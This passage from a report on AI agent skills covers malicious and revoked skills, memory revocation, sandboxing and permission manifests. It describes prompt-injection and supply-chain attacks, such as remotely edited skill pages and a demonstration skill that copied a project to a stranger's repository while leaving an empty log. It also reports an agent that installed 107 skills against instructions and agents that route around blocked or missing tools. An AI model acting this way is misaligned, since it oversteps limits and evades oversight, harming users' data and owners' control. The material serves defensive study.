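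AIR then edited the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script only reported the user's email address, which let AIR count the agents reached. AIR said it had reached about 26,000, but nobody has confirmed the figure, and the firm was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time.

The evidence for how the attack worked is stronger than the evidence for its scale. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraced the case from the public record on GitHub, including the submission and its review, and marked which claims had no source other than AIR. Three months after the demonstration, Hoppe described the attack as still live.

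A code skill can have the same weakness. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* includes skills that fetch their configuration from an attacker's address, and scripts that depend on outside packages without specifying an exact version. If the payments program installed the latest version of its file-reading library every month, it would run whatever the library's owner had published. The ransomware demonstration with MedusaLocker also relied on code that arrived after the user had approved the skill.

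SafeDep's list also covers attackers who take over the repository of a popular skill, either by breaking into an account or by claiming a repository that its owner has abandoned. Claims on abandoned repositories could become more common as skills stay in use after their models are retired and their authors lose interest. Someone who still fetches updates for a skill from 2025 may not notice that a different person now publishes them.

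The same kind of link can deliver a correction. AIR could have made every installed copy harmless by restoring the original page, without knowing who had the skill. If a trustworthy publisher kept the bank's column names on a page that the payments check read each month, the publisher could fix the check for every user on the day the bank renamed a column. Unlike a takedown, this would reach both installed copies and mirrors, provided they still used the link.

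Bike4Mind's *A Skill Is a Voice in Your Agent's Ear* describes a skill with instructions to fetch a small version file from the skill author's repository at the start of every session and mention any newer release. This is a sensible way to tell users about a correction, but the fetched text goes straight into the model's context. The skill's author can change that text at any time, so it could come to contain instructions that no user has reviewed.

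Most of the benefit would remain if an ordinary program fetched the file, checked the publisher's signature, and accepted only a version number or a withdrawal notice. The publisher would still have to control the address for as long as copies of the skill existed. If the registration lapsed and someone else took over the address, old skills that link to it without checking signatures would receive whatever the new owner chose to send.

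### What deletion leaves behind

An owner can miss copies even on a single computer. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that ran six agents. The main agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been told not to install a certain developer tool. Six hours later, a researcher forwarded it a discussion of the tool. The agent took the word "continue" as permission and began installing software.

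Within twelve minutes it had added 107 skills, overwritten the list of available skills and installed a system-wide package. A researcher noticed and stopped it. About 18 hours after the incident began, an oversight agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found and removed the package, but missed all 107 skill folders and the overwritten list, which no longer included the laboratory's 17 original skills. A forensic review found both problems days later.

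The oversight agent removed the item it had detected but did not look for everything else the same commands had changed. There was no attacker, and nobody had hidden these folders. An owner who keeps an inventory of installed skills can avoid this mistake by comparing the whole inventory with the disk after a clean-up. The laboratory also needed to restore the skills it had lost, which deletion could not do.

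Skills can also leave material outside their own folders. VirusTotal found skills with instructions for agents to write entries into persistent memory or configuration files, which can keep influencing the agent after the user removes the skill. VirusTotal gives no count because legitimate skills mention the same files.

An agent may then be able to rebuild a deleted skill from what is left. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVION*, call the leftover material "residual carriers". These include old transcripts, archives, memory entries and descriptions of tools. They represent the rebuilding of a skill as

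w = (s, t₁, …, tₘ, k, e),

where s is the leftover source, each t is a step that transforms it, k is the place where the result becomes permanent or usable, and e is the effect that an observer can check. For the payments check, s might be an old transcript, t a summary of its steps, k a new file in the skill library, and e the presence of the altered check in that file. Reading the transcript or discussing the old skill does not count as rebuilding it.

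The revoked skill came back in all 88 test cases run without a defence. Shan and colleagues' defence first removes traces of the skill from several places together, including the skill registry, memory, files and transcripts, and logs what it removed. It then labels any leftover material that the agent reads and tracks the label through later steps. The agent may summarise an old transcript, but the defence can block it from saving the summary as a working skill.

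This reduced the number of rebuilt skills from 88 to 10 (11.4% of the original number), and the agent could still complete all the legitimate test tasks. An earlier set of fixed rules had left 66. Shan and colleagues compared their defence with their own versions of three earlier defences on a separate set of 30 attacks and 10 legitimate tasks.

| Defence | Skills rebuilt | Legitimate tasks completed |
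|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| StruQ | 30 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Task Shield | 0 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| ClawGuard | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| OBLIVION | 6 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The experiments used dummy data and simulated registries, and each attack case specified both the leftover material and a way to rebuild a working skill from it. The result without defenses therefore shows that agents can rebuild a skill when suitable material remains, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, which nobody appears to have measured.

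### Records marked as revoked

Some memory systems keep outdated entries and mark them as invalid so that an owner can see which entries were current on a given date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems take the mark into account when retrieving entries. They stored an old policy and its replacement in each system, asked an ordinary question, and gave the retrieved text to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and its replacement did not.

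They write the status of a record r as ρ(r), which is 1 if the system reports the record as revoked, 0 if it reports it as current, and ⊥ if it reveals no status to the application. Retrieval normally returns the records closest in meaning to the question, whatever their status. The model receives only the text, without the status or the date, so it cannot determine which of two conflicting policies is in force. An application could request only records with ρ = 0, but only if the system reveals their status.

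None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had been revoked, and one recorded it but did not pass that record to the application. Two returned both the revoked policy and its replacement, and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. One of these two, mem0, returned both only when the researchers changed a setting that otherwise withholds expired records. With these two systems, the nine models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%).

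In five of the nine scenarios, the model's standing instructions explicitly prohibited the unsafe action. The researchers' remedy is a guard between the memory and the agent that withholds revoked records and records that conflict with their replacements. The guard can act only when the revocation mark is visible or the retrieved texts contradict each other.

The records in this study were policies rather than skills, but an agent's notes on how to run a task could fail in the same way. Suppose the office tells its agent to stop sending the supplier list to the outside address, and the memory system marks the old note as invalid but still returns it in searches. After the model is retired, its successor searches the same memory and may receive the old note first. Deleting the note would be safer, and the office can keep a dated copy elsewhere if it needs a record.

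### Is prose harder to erase than code?

Written instructions may be harder to remove than code. An agent can reword them in its memory and transcripts, and a search for the original text will miss those copies. A fragment may also be enough to preserve the skill, because a capable model can fill in missing steps, while half a program usually does not run.

The experiments do not test this directly. Shan and colleagues studied revoked skills that could be helper programs, tool descriptions or written steps, but did not break down their main results by form. Shen and colleagues tested only written policies. The laboratory's first clean-up missed 107 folders because nobody had checked for them, and it would also have missed 107 programs. VirusTotal's figures concern how hard malicious prose is to detect, not whether an owner can delete it after finding it.

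A capable agent also narrows the difference because it can recreate a deleted program from a description in an old transcript. To remove a code skill permanently, its owner may therefore also have to delete descriptions of it. To compare the two forms fairly, researchers would store one procedure as code and as written instructions, let agents use each for the same period, apply the same clean-up, and count how often an agent could restore the procedure. They should repeat the test with a newer model, which might restore it from fragments that the older model could not use.

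The office should first cancel the scheduler entry for any leftover program, because the program will run on the first of the next month with or without a model. Notes and transcripts have no effect until a model reads them, so the office has time to search them thoroughly before it connects an agent to them again.

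## Limits on what a running skill can do

A limit on what a skill can do works even if nobody has found the skill, whereas the office can cancel a scheduler entry only if it knows the entry exists. If the office's computer cannot connect to the outside address, the altered payments check cannot send the supplier list there, whether the transfer is a line of code or a written step. These limits also still apply when the model changes, because they do not rely on a model to detect harm.

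They do depend on somebody setting them up, and some apply only inside an agent's harness.

| Control | Who applies it | Does it limit a program that a scheduler starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule or prompt in the harness | The user or an administrator | No |
| File and network isolation by the operating system | The computer's owner, or the provider on a hosted service | Yes, if it covers that program |
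| Withdrawn credential | The account holder or the operator of the system | Yes, if the program needs it |
| Confirmation by the system that the skill acts on | That system's operator | Yes |
| Repair of a flaw that the skill uses | The software's maker, and whoever installs the update | Yes |

### Permission rules and isolation

Claude Code checks each tool call against rules that deny it, require the user's approval or allow it, in that order. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions can affect what Claude attempts but can't change the rules, so a successor model works under the same ones as its predecessor.

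The same principle applies to rules an owner writes into a skill. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, points out that a model may skip even a firmly worded instruction. A hook, a command the harness runs at a fixed point such as just before a tool call, can block a forbidden action every time. The office could therefore replace the written instruction "never contact suppliers" with a hook that blocks messages to suppliers' addresses.

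None of this affects the payments program when the scheduler starts it, because Claude Code is not involved. Even inside the harness, a rule that stops Claude's file tools from reading the supplier list does not stop a Python script from opening the same file.

An operating-system restriction applies to the running program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes one for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. By default, these commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved internet domains. Any program they start inherits the same limits. The commands can still read most files on the computer, so the network limit would have to keep the supplier list from being sent out.

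Claude's built-in file tools do not run inside this sandbox, so an owner who wants to protect a file needs a permission rule for those tools and a sandbox rule for scripts. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

The sandbox is also off by default, as slides from UT Austin note. If it is switched on but cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the owner has set this to be an error. During an overnight run, there may be nobody to see the warning. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

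Anthropic also publishes the sandbox software separately, and it can restrict programs unrelated to Claude. The office could set its scheduler to start the payments program inside the sandbox, with access to the payments folder and no network connection.

### The same skill on a hosted service and a local computer

Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md file can run in isolation on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a skill's scripts on the API run in a container that has no internet access and cannot install new packages, while a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer.

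A script in the altered payments check would therefore fail to send the supplier list from the API's container, but could send it from an office computer with no sandbox. An owner who tested the skill only on the API might conclude that it was harmless. The container would also block a script that downloads the payment file from the bank, so someone would have to upload the file instead.

Other services set limits differently. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox where an agent can install packages if network access is on, and the packages remain for later sessions in the same environment. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, where Anthropic runs the agent's main loop and the customer runs the tools and sets their limits. An owner who changes provider when a model retires may therefore change a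 skill's isolation as well as its interpreter, and should check both.

The right limits are hard to choose because a skill does not have to state what access it needs. Li and colleagues argue that without such a statement, neither a user nor an auditing tool can determine whether a sandbox is adequate. The format's optional list of tools helps little, because its effect depends on the harness. Claude Code uses the list when it authorises tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not use it. Owners have to find the limits by trial and error, and may grant broad access after the first failure.

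### What declared permissions achieve

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a sandbox that gives a skill only the access its author has declared. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *SkillGuard* (a separate project from Fan and colleagues' monitor for outdated skills, which has the same name). The system gives each skill a manifest listing permissions such as reading files or sending data to the web, and the harness checks every tool call against the list. Before a shell command runs, a small agent also examines any script the command calls to determine what access the script needs.

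The researchers wrote manifests for harmless skills from *Skill-Inject*, the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues. They then tested the benchmark's altered versions of those skills, which contain harmful steps. Some harmful steps blended in with the surrounding text and others were obvious. The table combines the two kinds, with 50 runs of each per agent. The figures for legitimate tasks come from the runs with blended steps.

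| Agent and model | Harmful steps carried out, without and with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard | Average time, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 and 45 of 100 | 39 and 39 of 42 | 258 and 343 seconds |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 and 10 of 100 | 40 and 32 of 41 | 190 and 365 seconds |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 and 3 of 100 | 29 and 29 of 41 | 338 and 193 seconds |

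SkillGuard stopped nearly half of the harmful steps overall, but Codex CLI completed eight fewer legitimate tasks with it. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests left out permissions the tasks needed. In the experiment, every request for a permission listed in the manifest was approved, so a careful user might have stopped more harm by refusing some of them.

Many of the remaining failures happened because the harmful step used a permission the skill already had. One altered email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outside address, using the same access it needed to send ordinary messages. If the payments check has a general permission to send email so that it can send its list to the finance manager, it can also send the list to a stranger. To prevent this, the manifest would have to name the permitted recipient.

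### Approvals that outlast the model

The single approval that Li and colleagues criticise covers whatever the skill tells the agent to do, and it stays valid in later sessions even if someone changes the skill. A user who approves a skill for checking payments has probably read a description about duplicate invoices and has not agreed to let the skill open network connections a year later.

When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it usually saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, but approvals to edit files end with the session. A user can also permanently allow a domain in the sandbox. Anthropic reduces the number of prompts because people who see too many stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

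These saved rules name commands and domains, not models. If the office allowed a command because Claude Opus 4.5 used it carefully, Claude Opus 5.5 can also use it without asking. The office should therefore review its saved approvals when a model retires and delete any that depended on trust in the old model's judgement.

### Credentials, confirmation and repair

Withdrawing a credential takes effect at the system that holds the data. If the bank cancels the password that the payments check uses, it will refuse the program on the timer, a model following the six steps, and any forgotten copy that has only that password. The account holder can usually cancel the password, and the bank can if the account holder does not. Withdrawing a key to a model stops only the requests made with that key to the model's provider.

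Cancelling a password does not recover data that a skill has already copied, and some systems keep existing sessions open after a password changes. Cancelling it also stops every legitimate program that shares the password. Giving each skill its own credential avoids interrupting those programs, and making that credential read-only limits the damage a faulty skill can do before anyone notices. The owner should also keep other credentials out of the skill's reach. Li and colleagues note that the settings a script inherits from its environment often hold keys for several services.

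Confirmation works the same way if the system receiving a request requires it. Suppose the office extends its program to request recalls of duplicate payments from the bank. A confirmation prompt in Claude Code would not appear when the scheduler runs the program. But if the bank requires the finance manager to approve each recall in the bank's app, the program cannot complete a recall alone. Because the manager has to read each request, the bank should require approval for recalls but not for every statement download.

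Developers can also fix the software that a harmful file exploits. Li and colleagues describe two flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings files run commands before the user had agreed to trust the project, or redirect the user's login tokens to an outside address. Updates fixed both flaws, so on an updated computer those tricks fail in every copy of such a file, including copies nobody has found.

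Such repairs solve only part of the problem. This was the only one of the seven incidents studied by Li and colleagues that resulted from a defect in a particular product. The altered payments check does not depend on a defect, because it reads a file it is supposed to read and then makes an ordinary connection. The bank could still reduce the harm by leaving account numbers out of the file.

### What an action log can miss

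A record of an agent's actions may contain too little for owners to catch misuse. Mitiga's *007* is a security company's account of its own demonstration. Its researchers gave the coding agent Cursor a skill for writing software tests. The agent wrote good tests but also copied the entire project to a public repository that the researchers controlled. The user had to respond only four times and received a tidy summary of the work. After two runs, Cursor's log of skill activity was empty.

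Li and colleagues write that Mitiga published this skill on skills.sh and inflated its ratings, but Mitiga's own account describes those steps only as things an attacker might do. The demonstration therefore shows that the copying worked but does not establish that the skill spread. Mitiga's *PromptLogger* later described six real cases in public repositories where instruction files sent out data from coding agents, often leaving an empty audit log.

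A fuller log might not have helped much, because coding agents read project files and upload code every day. The harm lay in which files the agent sent and where it sent them. The upload left traces on GitHub, including a new branch, but the victim would have had no reason to look in a stranger's repository. A list of approved domains could also have let the upload through, because software teams often need GitHub. Anthropic names GitHub's domain as an example of one broad enough to let data out.

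The payments check is easier to monitor because it needs no network access once its file has arrived, so any connection it makes after that is suspicious. The office would have to record connections in the operating system or on the network, since a program run by a timer writes nothing to an agent's log.

### Closing one route

An ordinary program can use only the methods its programmer gave it. If the altered check sends the supplier list through one email service and the office blocks that service, the transfer fails until somebody edits the code. A capable model following the instruction "send the list to this address" might try another email account, a web form or a file-sharing service.

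Suppose an owner has closed each of m available routes with probability c, independently of the others. A program with one route fails with probability c, while a model that tries all m routes fails with probability cᵐ. With illustrative values of c = 0.9 and m = 3, these probabilities are 90% and about 73%. The difference disappears if a single limit closes every route, as cutting off the whole network would. It also narrows if a programmer writes several routes into the program, or if the model stops after one failure.

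This argument is an inference, because no published study appears to have blocked one interface and then compared the same procedure as a program and as written instructions, but there is evidence for parts of it. *C-World* (2026), which creates test environments for agents, describes a run in which the testers withdrew a flight-search tool and the agent switched to another. In another run, a service was temporarily unavailable, and the agent retried the same tool with a narrower request. *SkVM* describes a test in which researchers removed a software library, and Claude Opus 4.6 reinstalled it and finished the task.

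In all three cases, the agent was dealing with something missing rather than something forbidden. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) explains how the two can be confused. In its example, an agent has to scan a report before uploading it, but the scanning service is down. The agent could find another scanner or upload the report unscanned. Both achieve the user's goal, but uploading the report unscanned removes a protection that nobody decided to remove.

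Pan and colleagues came closer to testing prohibition. After SkillGuard denied an action, Claude Code tended to stop, while Codex CLI tended to make a new plan. Codex CLI still had the largest fall in harmful steps, so its new plans seldom did the same harm another way. The models were small, and SkillGuard checked every tool call for a kind of access instead of blocking a single interface. A stronger successor could behave differently if only one interface were blocked.

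Some harnesses encourage the model to try again. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude Code prompts Claude to analyse the failure, and Claude may ask to run the command outside the sandbox. The user must approve this under the normal permission rules, and an owner can turn the option off. A clear instruction to stop may also help prevent further attempts. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from faulty tools, includes a prompt that tells the model to halt and report the problem if no available approach can complete a required step.

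A direct test would be to give an agent the same procedure as code and as written instructions, block one interface, and count how often each version still achieved the result. Researchers should repeat the test, telling the agent in one run that the interface is forbidden and in another that it is merely unavailable, and then try a newer model. Until then, the owner of an instruction skill is safer limiting a whole resource, such as all outgoing connections, than limiting one tool that uses it.

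### Skills that need broad access

Tight limits suit the payments check, which reads one folder and writes to another, better than they suit some other skills. Li and colleagues point out that a strict sandbox is incompatible with a document skill that must read and write files throughout a project. Anthropic says some common developer tools, including Docker, do not work inside its sandbox, so an owner who needs them has to run them outside it.

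One compromise is to set limits for each task instead of each skill. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that records periods of focused work and charts them. Without being asked, the skill also sent its report to an outside recipient and collected information about the computer. The paper's system treats an action as excessive if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. The system found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or 9.6%.

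SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that these actions can run only when a task calls for them. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task tested still succeeded. But the removal test could be too strict for some precautions, such as backing up a file before editing it, which may look unnecessary whenever the edit goes well. The rewrite also protects only the copy that receives it, and if the new condition is a written instruction, it works only if a model follows it.

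If a document skill needs access to the whole project, the owner can at least cut off the network, keep backups where the skill cannot reach them, and require a person to approve large deletions. A successor model could still misread an instruction and damage a file, but the owner could restore the file from a backup.
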